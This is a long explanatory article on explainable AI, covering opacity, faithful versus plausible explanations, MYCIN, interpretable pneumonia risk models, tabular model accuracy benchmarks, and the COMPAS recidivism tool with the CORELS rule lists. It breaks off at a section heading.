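# Explainable AI: what can be explained about transparent and opaque algorithms

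## Opacity, explanation and the aims of explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to give people reasons for what algorithms do. These algorithms range from scoring rules with a handful of entries to neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers. Nobody can read a large neural network the way anyone can read a short scoring rule, so researchers have built procedures that describe its behaviour from outside, tools for examining its internal calculations, and new designs meant to be easier to follow. Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies act on the output of such systems, and people who use or are affected by them often want to know why they produced a particular output.

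Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. It scores applicants with the points table below and lends to anyone who reaches 50 points. The numbers are invented, but the input variables (the facts fed to the model) resemble those that *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists for the models of FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO uses logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and gives ease of interpretation as a reason.

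| Input variable | Points |
|---|---|
| Average age of accounts | under 3 years: 5; 3 to 8 years: 15; over 8 years: 25 |
| Debt as a share of credit limit | over 50%: 5; 30 to 50%: 15; under 30%: 30 |
| Late payments in two years | three or more: 0; one or two: 15; none: 30 |
| Accounts in good standing | none or one: 0; two to four: 10; five or more: 15 |

An applicant's accounts are four years old on average. She uses 55% of her credit limit, has paid late once and has three accounts in good standing. She scores 15 + 5 + 15 + 10 = 45, and the bank refuses her the loan. A clerk can explain the whole decision on one sheet of paper, and can add that she would have scored 55 and received the loan if she had used 45% of her limit.

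Suppose that another bank feeds the same four facts, along with several hundred others from her account history, into a large neural network. The network multiplies, adds and transforms these inputs through many layers and estimates a 9% chance of default. The bank's ceiling is 8%, so it refuses her too. Its engineers have every number in the calculation, but neither they nor she could learn from those numbers why she missed the ceiling. The bank can tell her the estimate and the inputs, and it can rerun the network with altered inputs to see how the estimate changes. To explain anything further, it needs a separate procedure, and someone then has to check whether the resulting explanation matches what the network computed.

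### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when a person cannot find out or follow why it gave its output. Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the complexity of models that learn from data at large scale. In *What's happening inside the black box?*, Danaher (2016) sets out these distinctions and matches each source with a remedy.

Owners keep algorithms secret because rivals might copy them or people might game them. The worry about gaming has some basis. Lipton points out that a borrower can improve her debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending as before, which makes her no more able to repay. But secrecy has no special connection with neural networks, since a bank that hid its points table would leave its customers just as ignorant. The remedies are legal and institutional. Danaher, for example, suggests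 auditors who inspect algorithms on the public's behalf, as regulators inspect medicines. The article *algorithmic opacity as a principal agent problem* argues that far less secrecy is justified than people commonly assume, because owners could disclose algorithms in stages or to selected audiences.

Technical illiteracy remains a problem even when source code is fully disclosed, because most people cannot read it. Danaher proposed better teaching and journalists who can explain the code to the public. Complexity makes algorithms opaque even to trained readers with full access. A learning algorithm may draw on billions of examples, each with thousands of properties, and it revises its own rules as it trains. Danaher saw redesigning the system as the only solution to this second problem.

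Complexity is the source of opacity that research on explanation can hope to address. Such research may also help with illiteracy, because people who cannot read code can follow an account in plain words. It cannot force anyone to disclose a secret, and it cannot settle every complaint that people phrase as a demand for reasons. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reports a list by the computer scientist Ed Felten that includes unreasonableness and injustice as well as confidentiality and complexity. If the points table took off 20 points for living in a certain district, every applicant could understand the rule and still object to it.

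### What people want when they ask why

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications because he thought XAI researchers were mostly relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. The finding he stresses most is that people ask contrastive questions, meaning they want to know why one thing happened rather than another they had expected. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, but whether an answer is useful depends on it. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

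The loan applicant's question has several possible foils. She may wonder why the bank refused her rather than accepting her, why it refused her but accepted her neighbour, or why it refused her this year after lending to her last year. With the points table, a clerk can answer all three by subtracting her total from the 50-point threshold, or her entries from her neighbour's or her own a year ago. The clerk can also subtract the network's estimates, but has no list of entries to account for the difference between 9% and 6%.

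Contrast also makes explaining easier. In Miller's example, a program sorts pictures of small animals. To explain why it labelled one a spider rather than a beetle, we need only mention that the animal has eight legs instead of six, and can leave out the eyes and wings. Philosophers still disagree about whether every explanation has this form. Some of those Miller cites hold that questions asked from plain curiosity have no implied alternative, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a further objection, that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts. For XAI, it is probably enough that an answer about one case and one alternative is easier to produce and understand than an account of the whole model.

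Miller also finds that people pick one or two causes out of many, find causes more satisfying than statistics, and fit an explanation to what the listener already believes. He therefore argues that displaying a model's full chain of causes is not the same as explaining its decision. He warns too that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

### Reading a model and describing it from outside

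Lipton asked what it takes for a person to understand a model, and found that researchers used "interpretable" for several different properties. He distinguished three senses of transparency.

The strictest form of transparency is *simulatability*, which means that a person can take the inputs and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. The points table meets this standard because it requires only four look-ups and a sum. A model's size matters more here than its type. Lipton argues that a linear model with a very large number of inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

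*Decomposability* requires that each input, number and calculation has a meaning that someone can put into words. In the points table, an applicant who uses more than half of the credit limit gets 25 points fewer than one in the best band. But such meanings can change when other inputs are added or removed. In one of Lipton's examples, vaccination may be associated with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model's inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

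*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Such a guarantee matters to an engineer who must retrain the model on new data, though it is of little use to an applicant.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. To match a neural network's accuracy, a linear model often needs inputs that specialists have combined and transformed until they are hard to interpret, whereas the network can use raw data that people recognise. Lipton adds that human decision-makers have none of the three properties.

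Researchers still lack an agreed test of whether a model is explainable. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) complain that the usual standard remains "we know it when we see it". In the test they propose, the explainer divides the model into parts, states what each part does, and gives evidence for each claim. The explainer then does the same for the way the parts combine, until the claims cover the entire model. They apply this test to PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk that doctors use in New Zealand. Like Lipton, they conclude that a large regression may fail the test while a sparse neural network passes. They also insist that an explanation must describe the model accurately and suit a particular audience and purpose, but need not show that the model is right about the world. For example, the points table shows exactly how the applicant got 45 points,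 but gives no evidence that people with 45 points fail to repay.

A *transparent model* is one whose own structure can explain its predictions, as the points table does. A *black box* is a model whose path from input to output is secret or too complex for a person to follow, like the bank's network. A *post-hoc explanation* comes from a separate procedure applied after training. For example, an engineer might vary each input in turn and report that the debt ratio affected the network's estimate most.

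A *local explanation* covers one prediction, such as this applicant's 45 points, and a *global explanation* covers the model's general behaviour, for instance that late payments can take up to 30 points off anyone's score. A post-hoc explanation can be global. For example, an engineer could train a small decision tree to imitate the network across all applicants, and the tree would explain the network's general behaviour. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless treats "local" and "post hoc" as the same thing.

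In practice, the distinction between *faithfulness* and *plausibility* causes the most trouble. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches the computation that produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it sounds right to a person. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that the network marked her down for paying late. She remembers the late payment and finds the reason plausible. If the network would have produced the same 9% without it, and the estimate actually depended on her postcode, the explanation is unfaithful. An explanation can also be perfectly faithful but useless to her, such as a printout of the network's every calculation.

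Lipton describes a system in which such a mismatch could easily arise. One model learned to choose actions in a game, and its designers trained a second model to explain the strategy in words by imitating human players' explanations. Because the second model was trained to imitate these explanations, its own could be convincing without describing how the first model made its choices. People also give misleading explanations, and Lipton cites reports that admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Users' approval is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, and anyone who tunes a system to produce explanations people like may be training it to mislead them.

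### Who is asking

Whether an explanation is good also depends on who needs it. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a semi-autonomous car that does not slow down for a cyclist. The explanation that engineers need would be useless to the driver, and vice versa. Engineers who investigate afterwards need a detailed record of every stage of the car's processing. The driver only needs to know, in time to brake, that the car has not recognised the cyclist.

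In the loan example, a developer at the bank wants to find faults, such as an input that the network should not rely on but does, and can tolerate technical detail. A loan officer, like a doctor using a diagnostic program, has to decide whether to follow the output in a particular case. That requires some sense of where the model tends to go wrong. Lipton suggests that trust may depend on which cases a model gets right as well as how many.

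The applicant may think the decision is wrong and want it reversed, which requires *contestability*. Lipton argues that an explanation helps with this only if it contains claims that someone could show to be false and there is a way to change the decision if they are. Or she may accept the decision and want to know what to do before she applies again, which is called *recourse*. The explanation "Your debt is above half of your limit" helps with both, since she can check it and act on it.

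A regulator examines the pattern of decisions across all applicants and needs records that an auditor can trace. Beaudouin and colleagues think that a serious accident or lawsuit may warrant handing over source code and training data, but that in other situations source code may explain little. They think an explanation is worth requiring only where its benefits to society exceed the cost of producing it and storing the records.

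### From MYCIN to the modern programme

Programs could give reasons for their conclusions half a century ago. MYCIN, which a team at Stanford University began in the early 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections by applying rules that the team had written with medical experts. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strong evidence, 0.8 on the program's scale of certainty, that it is *Neisseria*. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the team's book, the explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the designers, had added a command that displayed the current rule in code, and his colleagues saw that doctors could use the same display if it were in English.

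*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the mature version of MYCIN's explanation system. The team built every rule from 60 basic elements, each with an English template. MYCIN also recorded the goals it pursued and the rules it tried. When it asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then printed the rule it was trying to apply, the conditions already met and the conclusion that would follow. A second WHY showed the larger goal, and HOW showed which rule or answer from the doctor had produced an earlier finding. These explanations were faithful by construction, because the program translated the rules it actually used.

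Even so, these explanations left out why the rules were correct. William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and soon puzzled over a rule against giving tetracycline to children under seven. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The medical reason is that the drug can permanently discolour growing teeth, but a doctor who typed WHY would have seen only the rule. The team called the missing part support knowledge, meaning the mechanism that links a rule's conditions to its conclusion. A program can therefore report its reasoning accurately without giving the reason a person is looking for. When the team later surveyed 200 physicians, the physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a program of this kind.

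MYCIN could print its rules, but learned models such as neural networks have no hand-written rules to print. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers tried to make up for this with *rule extraction*, which reduces a network's calculations to a series of if-then statements. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) traces the label "black box" for neural networks to the same decade. Beaudouin and colleagues quote Gerald Peterson's 1993 warning that nobody would use neural networks in critical applications until people could trust them to perform reliably, and that such trust required understanding their inner workings. By then, some hand-written systems had also accumulated so many rules that their users could no longer follow them.

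The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but Beaudouin and colleagues date the field's revival to 2016 and give three causes. Researchers needed tools to explain the results of deep neural networks. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which made explanation a question of legal rights. And manufacturers wanted to use AI in safety-critical products that they would have to certify. A research programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, then popularised the name.

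### Read, explain, or justify in another way

The field's central question is whether people should choose models they can read, explain those they cannot, or justify using unreadable models by other means, such as testing, monitoring and a right of appeal.

A readable model avoids the problem of faithfulness because the model is its own explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for using such models wherever the stakes are high. They may, however, be less accurate. Lipton worries that a transparent model adopted to win doctors' trust could get in the way of better health care, and says that anyone who gives up predictive power should have a better reason than an institution's dislike of new methods. Post-hoc explanation keeps the opaque model's accuracy, but its value depends on whether it is faithful to that model.

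Lipton points out that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted without an explanation. But he traces the demand for explanations to a gap between what accuracy tests measure and what people care about. A crime-forecasting model may predict well and still reproduce racial bias in its training data, and using its forecasts to send more police to the same neighbourhoods may help perpetuate that bias. Testing can replace explanation only to the extent that the tests cover such harms.

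Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, observes that in many fields nobody can replace a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with a decision tree, so institutions can no longer follow Rudin's advice. He also rejects post-hoc explanation, because small changes to an input can alter the explanation even when the prediction stays the same, and because a person who disputes the explanation is disputing only an approximation of the model. He proposes taking the decision away from the language model. Experts would set out the relevant variables and their probabilities beforehand in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts bear on which conclusions. For a benefit claim, the variables would include income, residency and employment status. The language model would turn the claimant's documents into values for those variables, and the Bayesian network would do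 the reasoning. Leonelli concedes that the translation step is unsolved. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network's reasoning will be readable and correct but based on the wrong income.

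## A pneumonia risk model that doctors can read and correct

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tested whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A model would estimate each patient's risk of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home, which is cheaper and, for people who are not very ill, safer. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers judged them too risky to try on real patients and chose logistic regression, the weighted-sum method that FICO uses for credit scores. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

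The project had also tested a program that learns if-then rules. From one set of patient records, it learned that people with a history of asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. But the new model was supposed to help decide whom to admit. If it rated asthmatics as low-risk, doctors might send them home without that treatment, and asthmatics who stay out of hospital are in much greater danger than other patients.

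A standard accuracy test would probably not have exposed the problem. Researchers test a model on records they held back from training, but the asthmatics in those records had usually received intensive care too. A model that treated asthma as protective would therefore have scored better than one that did not.

The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive especially aggressive treatment, and a network might then learn that pregnancy lowers risk. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

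This caution meant using a model that predicted deaths less well. On one of the project's datasets, the network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Curves that add up to a risk

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's data with a model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. Logistic regression gives each input variable a single weight, so an extra year of age has to count for as much at 30 as at 80. A *generalised additive model* gives each variable a curve instead. Caruana and colleagues also added a few surfaces, each showing the joint effect of two variables:

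log-odds of death = constant + curve(age) + curve(asthma) + … + surface(age, cancer) + …

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. A value of 0 means a 50% risk, and −2.2 means about 10%, which is close to the average for these patients.

This example uses invented numbers for an elderly patient with asthma. The constant is −2.2, her age adds 0.8, and her asthma subtracts 0.5. Her other values are average and add nothing. The table shows her risk under the model as trained and after two possible corrections.

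| Asthma term | Log-odds | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| As learned (−0.5) | −2.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.9 | 13% |
| Deleted | −2.2 + 0.8 = −1.4 | 20% |
| Redrawn by a doctor (+0.5) | −2.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 = −0.9 | 29% |

Both corrections are quick and leave every other curve unchanged. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not shift everyone's predictions up or down. The records contain too few asthmatics who went without intensive care to show which correction is better, so someone has to estimate the risk for such patients from medical knowledge.

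The training program builds the curves by *boosting*, which means fitting a long series of very small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. Each tree uses only one variable, so all the trees for age add up to a single age curve. The program then ranks every pair of variables by how well the pair accounts for the remaining errors. The pneumonia data had 46 variables and therefore 1,035 possible pairs, and the final model used 10 of those pairs. The model therefore had 56 curves and surfaces, few enough for a doctor to look through in one sitting.

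### What the curves revealed

The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model again associated asthma with lower risk. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, patterns that nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since such patients may get earlier and more intensive treatment. They proposed to investigate before removing or redrawing those curves.

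The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The team checked the records and found no patients in that range. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had entered zero whenever the rate was normal or not measured. In the age curve, risk jumped at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it could be an accident of the sample.

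The curves showed what the model had learned, but readers needed outside knowledge to find its mistakes. The curve for cancer rises and the curve for asthma falls, and a reader with no medical training would have no reason to trust one more than the other. Doctors could tell that the asthma curve was wrong because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a jump in risk at age 86, so only more data can show whether that jump is real.

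### What readability costs in accuracy

The additive model also predicted slightly better than its competitors on the pneumonia data. Caruana and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The table gives the AUC for each method. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and LogitBoost is a form of boosting without the one-variable restriction.

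| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The differences are small, and the table leaves out the neural networks that prompted the debate. In the 1990s, those networks had beaten logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset by about 0.02, slightly more than the additive model's margin of 0.014. The study shows that a readable model can perform about as well as tree-based black boxes, but not that such a model could have matched the hospital project's best network.

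The modern version of this model is the *Explainable Boosting Machine* (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how the EBM is trained in rounds, each adding one small tree for every variable in turn, so that an effect shared by several variables is not attributed to only one of them. The EBM averages the curves from many models trained this way, each on a different sample of the data. On a standard task of predicting who earns over $50,000 a year, the paper reports an AUC of 0.928 for the EBM and 0.927 for XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees.

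The EBM is probably the best general choice among readable models for tables of data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) used 216 real datasets to compare nine interpretable methods for predicting a number and seven for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Four methods appear in both groups. For numbers, the EBM ranked first, although its lead over *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula, was not statistically significant in a direct comparison. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had a slight advantage, and most of the other methods performed similarly. The comparison included no black boxes, so it cannot show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by choosing a readable model.

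To measure that loss of accuracy now, we have to compare the EBM with tabular foundation models, which have overtaken boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks. A *tabular foundation model* is a large neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of other tables, often artificial ones. Given a table of past cases with known outcomes and a new case, it predicts the new outcome without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one that has 220 million internal numbers and can take in a million rows. It ranks first of 89 methods on *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets chosen from 1,053. Simpler neural networks, which are also opaque, still do better when carefully tuned and combined, both on very large tables and on some tests where the new cases come from a later period or a different group, such as a hospital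 absent from the training data.

TabArena ranks methods mainly by how often they win, and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) reports accuracy directly for four collections of datasets. Its comparison includes TabICLv2, a foundation model; CatBoost, another program for boosted trees; and TICL³, the paper's own attempt at an inspectable foundation model.

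| Average accuracy (%) | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost (opaque) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| TICL³ | 85.6 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| EBM | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The EBM is zero to two percentage points less accurate than boosted trees. It is 1.4 to 5.1 points less accurate than the foundation model, or 14 to 51 more wrong answers per thousand cases. The gap may be different in practice. Eisenberg and colleagues trained every method on at most 1,600 rows, which may favour foundation models, since Erickson and colleagues found them strongest on small datasets. But TabPFN-3.5 outranks TabICLv2 on TALENT, so the gap to the best black box there may be larger.

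Transparent models for tabular data are therefore somewhat less accurate than opaque ones in 2026, and the difference varies a good deal from one dataset to another. A hospital would have to train both kinds on its own records to measure the difference. It would also have to keep the asthma patients in mind, because using a pattern that holds in the test data can raise a model's benchmark score even when acting on that pattern would be dangerous.

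### Looking inside a foundation model

Some researchers are trying to avoid this trade-off by making foundation models easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last stage of the model TabICL with a weighted average of past outcomes. The network computes how similar each past case is to the new one and gives more weight to similar cases. A doctor could then look up the past patients behind a prediction. Across 55 datasets, this version was right 82.87% of the time, compared with 82.91% for an opaque version trained in the same way.

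A doctor would have too many patients to look up. The weights were spread so widely that a typical prediction rested on the equivalent of 29% of the training cases, which would be about 2,800 patients in a training set the size of the pneumonia study's. When Miftachov and colleagues restricted each prediction to the five most similar cases, accuracy fell to 81.28%. Even then, a doctor would see which five patients the network had matched but not why they counted as similar. The researchers found some reassurance in a diabetes dataset, where the matched patients resembled each other most in blood glucose and body mass index, both established risk factors.

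TICL³ works with variables instead of past cases. It first fits a weighted sum that imitates the foundation model's predictions across the whole dataset. For each new case, it then uses the foundation model to find 400 similar cases and fits a second weighted sum to the first one's errors on those cases. The two sums together make the prediction, so anyone can see how much each variable contributed to the score. TICL³ comes within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2.

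Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that these contributions do not show how a variable affected the choice of similar cases or the weights, so a variable with a weight of zero may still have changed the prediction. A small change in a case can also bring in different neighbours and change its explanation abruptly. TICL³ lets people read individual predictions, but it is much harder to correct than the additive model because every patient gets a new formula. A doctor cannot correct the effect of asthma once for everyone. If she removed it from the shared sum before the second stage, the program could put it back when it fitted the leftover errors.

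### When a readable model is too large to read

The same loss can happen to models that people call interpretable. The readmission model in Caruana and colleagues' study had 3,956 input variables and 4,456 terms. The researchers examined only three patients and the six terms that raised each one's risk most. One patient's list consisted of chemotherapy and related drugs, which suggested a cancer that was not responding to treatment. The researchers argue that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, and that sorting them gives a doctor a clear picture.

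That is a good way to explain a prediction, but a poor way to find another error like the one about asthma. A dangerous term lowers the predicted risk, so it would not appear among the terms that raise a patient's risk most. If it concerned a rare condition, it would also rank low on a list sorted by effect on overall accuracy. Caruana and colleagues suggest several other ways to sort the terms, including by the largest effect a term can have on any patient. This would help, but someone would still have to work through a very long list.

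Decision trees have a similar problem. Each path through a tree is a plain rule, but the number of paths can double with every extra level. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels, or at most 64 paths, because deeper trees would often have hundreds or thousands of branching points and end points. They also tested a method that searches for the smallest accurate tree. It produced much smaller but slightly less accurate trees, and took about a hundred times as long to train.

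XNNTab is a neural network that is interpretable only in a loose sense. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained it on tables, separated its internal activity into features (patterns that ideally each stand for one thing), and searched for a short rule to describe each feature. Its prediction is a weighted sum of these features. It matched or came close to XGBoost on most of seven datasets. The rules average about two conditions each, but a single decision involves about 3 rules for spam detection and about 115 for classifying forest cover. Some of the features the network uses have no rule. For spam, the rules cover only 31% to 56% of the cases that strongly activate their features. The rules are post-hoc descriptions of parts of the network, so they can be unfaithful in the same way as post-hoc descriptions of a whole network.

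Merry and colleagues' test requires an explanation of each part of a model and of how the parts combine, which helps explain why size matters. They consider a regression with 10,000 variables. Each variable is easy to explain because it has one weight, but the explanation of the whole would be that 10,000 things add up, which is true but not useful. Such a model could still pass if its variables fell into meaningful groups that someone could explain one at a time. For PREDICT, the heart-risk model, they explained 12 variables separately, combined them into four groups such as demographics and treatment effects, and then explained how the groups combine.

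The pneumonia model would have a reasonable chance of passing the test, because Caruana and colleagues already list its 46 variables under patient history, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. The X-ray findings are named observations, such as a collapsed lung, whereas a model that works from the image itself starts with only pixels. Grouping the 4,456 terms in the readmission model would be far harder, though the test has no size limit. A regulator could use the test to ask for something definite, but the intended audience decides whether an explanation is good enough, so two regulators could still reach different verdicts on the same model.

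Even a small additive model is easy to misread when its variables are correlated. Caruana and colleagues warn that its curves, like the vaccination effect in Lipton's flu example, depend on which other variables the model includes. Suppose a hospital tried to fix the asthma problem by removing asthma from the data and retraining the model. The model also uses wheezing and chronic lung disease, and many asthmatics have one or both. The new model could lower its risk estimates for those patients through these two curves, and a doctor checking for asthma would find no curve to correct. Deleting the asthma curve from the finished model avoids this, but any part of the effect that the other curves had already absorbed would remain. Each curve shows exactly what the model adds for a given value, but not how the condition affects a patient, and a different set of curves might have predicted deaths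 just as well.

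## Recidivism scores: the secret COMPAS tool and a short list of rules

Doctors can correct the pneumonia model because they can see its curves. Many American courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its calculation may be just as easy to read as the pneumonia model, but the score's owner keeps the calculation secret. Northpointe, now Equivant, developed COMPAS in 1998. By 2018 officials had used it to assess more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

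Officials enter answers to more than 130 questions into COMPAS, some from the defendant's criminal file and some from an interview. The program returns three scores from 1 to 10, for misconduct before trial, for any new offence and for violent offences. Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the answers. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that its documentation suggests people could understand the model if the company published it. COMPAS is therefore opaque mainly because Northpointe keeps it secret, rather than because it is complex.

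### What Eric Loomis could find out

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS chart that rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation. He imposed sentences that included six years of confinement.

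Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a secret calculation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal without dissent. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge and could dispute any wrong answers in it. The report listed 21 questions about his record with the answers, including 12 earlier arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation.

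But he could not find out how much any answer had raised his scores. An expert witness for Loomis testified that courts did not know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how the program used sex: Loomis said that being male counted as a risk factor, while the state's lawyers said that the program compared each person with others of the same sex. The court approved the use of sex without establishing which account was right. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. She noted that the court had still refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, although it "needed all the help it could get."

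The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report that contains the scores must also carry a written warning that mentions the secrecy and the studies that question whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as high-risk too often. Judges learn from the warning that they should be careful, but not how much to discount a particular score. The US Supreme Court declined Loomis's request to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

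### Three rules in place of 130 questions

Courts that bought COMPAS had in effect assumed that no transparent model would be accurate enough. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested that assumption on records that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from Broward County, Florida. The records covered 6,907 people who had received COMPAS scores before trial in 2013 and 2014, and showed whether prosecutors charged them with a new crime within two years. An algorithm named CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned this list from them:

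1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The researchers trained CORELS ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the records for testing. Its lists were right about 66.5% of the people in the test sets, and COMPAS about 66.0%, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of a new charge. Accuracy typically varied by almost two percentage points from one tenth to another, so the half-point difference doesn't show that either is more accurate. Both figures are modest, since 46% of the people in the data faced a new charge and predicting "no" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time.

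The lists and COMPAS also made similar errors. Both wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and more often missed white defendants who later faced new charges. CORELS had access to race in one set of trials and never used it. But Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records, with an average of 4.4 past crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants, so more of them met the third rule. The list may be unfair, but anyone who objects can point to the rule responsible. A defendant with Loomis's record would presumably have met the third rule too, and would have known which count to dispute.

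### How CORELS proves that its list is the best

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases predicted wrongly + 0.005 × number of rules.

The penalty keeps lists short. Each training set held 6,217 people, so an extra rule has to correct about 31 predictions to outweigh the penalty. The algorithm had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Because the order of the rules matters, these conditions can form about 25 billion different lists of five rules alone.

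CORELS can skip nearly all of them because the first rule that fits a person settles the prediction, so later rules cannot correct an earlier rule's mistake. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and is wrong about 33% of people, which gives it a value of 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. CORELS then tests two opening rules that together are already wrong about 34% of all the people. Any list that starts with these rules must have a value of at least 0.34 + 0.010 = 0.350, however good its remaining rules are, so the algorithm can discard every such list without examining it.

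Other shortcuts remove more lists. No rule in the best list can apply to fewer than about 31 people, for example, and when several openings contain the same rules in different orders, CORELS keeps only the best order. Once it has examined or ruled out every possibility, the best list it has found is provably optimal. CORELS generally finds this list within seconds and completes the proof within about ten minutes.

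The proof covers only the training data, the available conditions and the chosen penalty. It does not show that the list will do best on new defendants, or that no other kind of model could beat it. But if CORELS produces a poor list, the problem must be the data or the restriction to short lists, whereas an ordinary rule-learning program might have missed a better list without anyone being able to tell.

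### Why so many models do equally well

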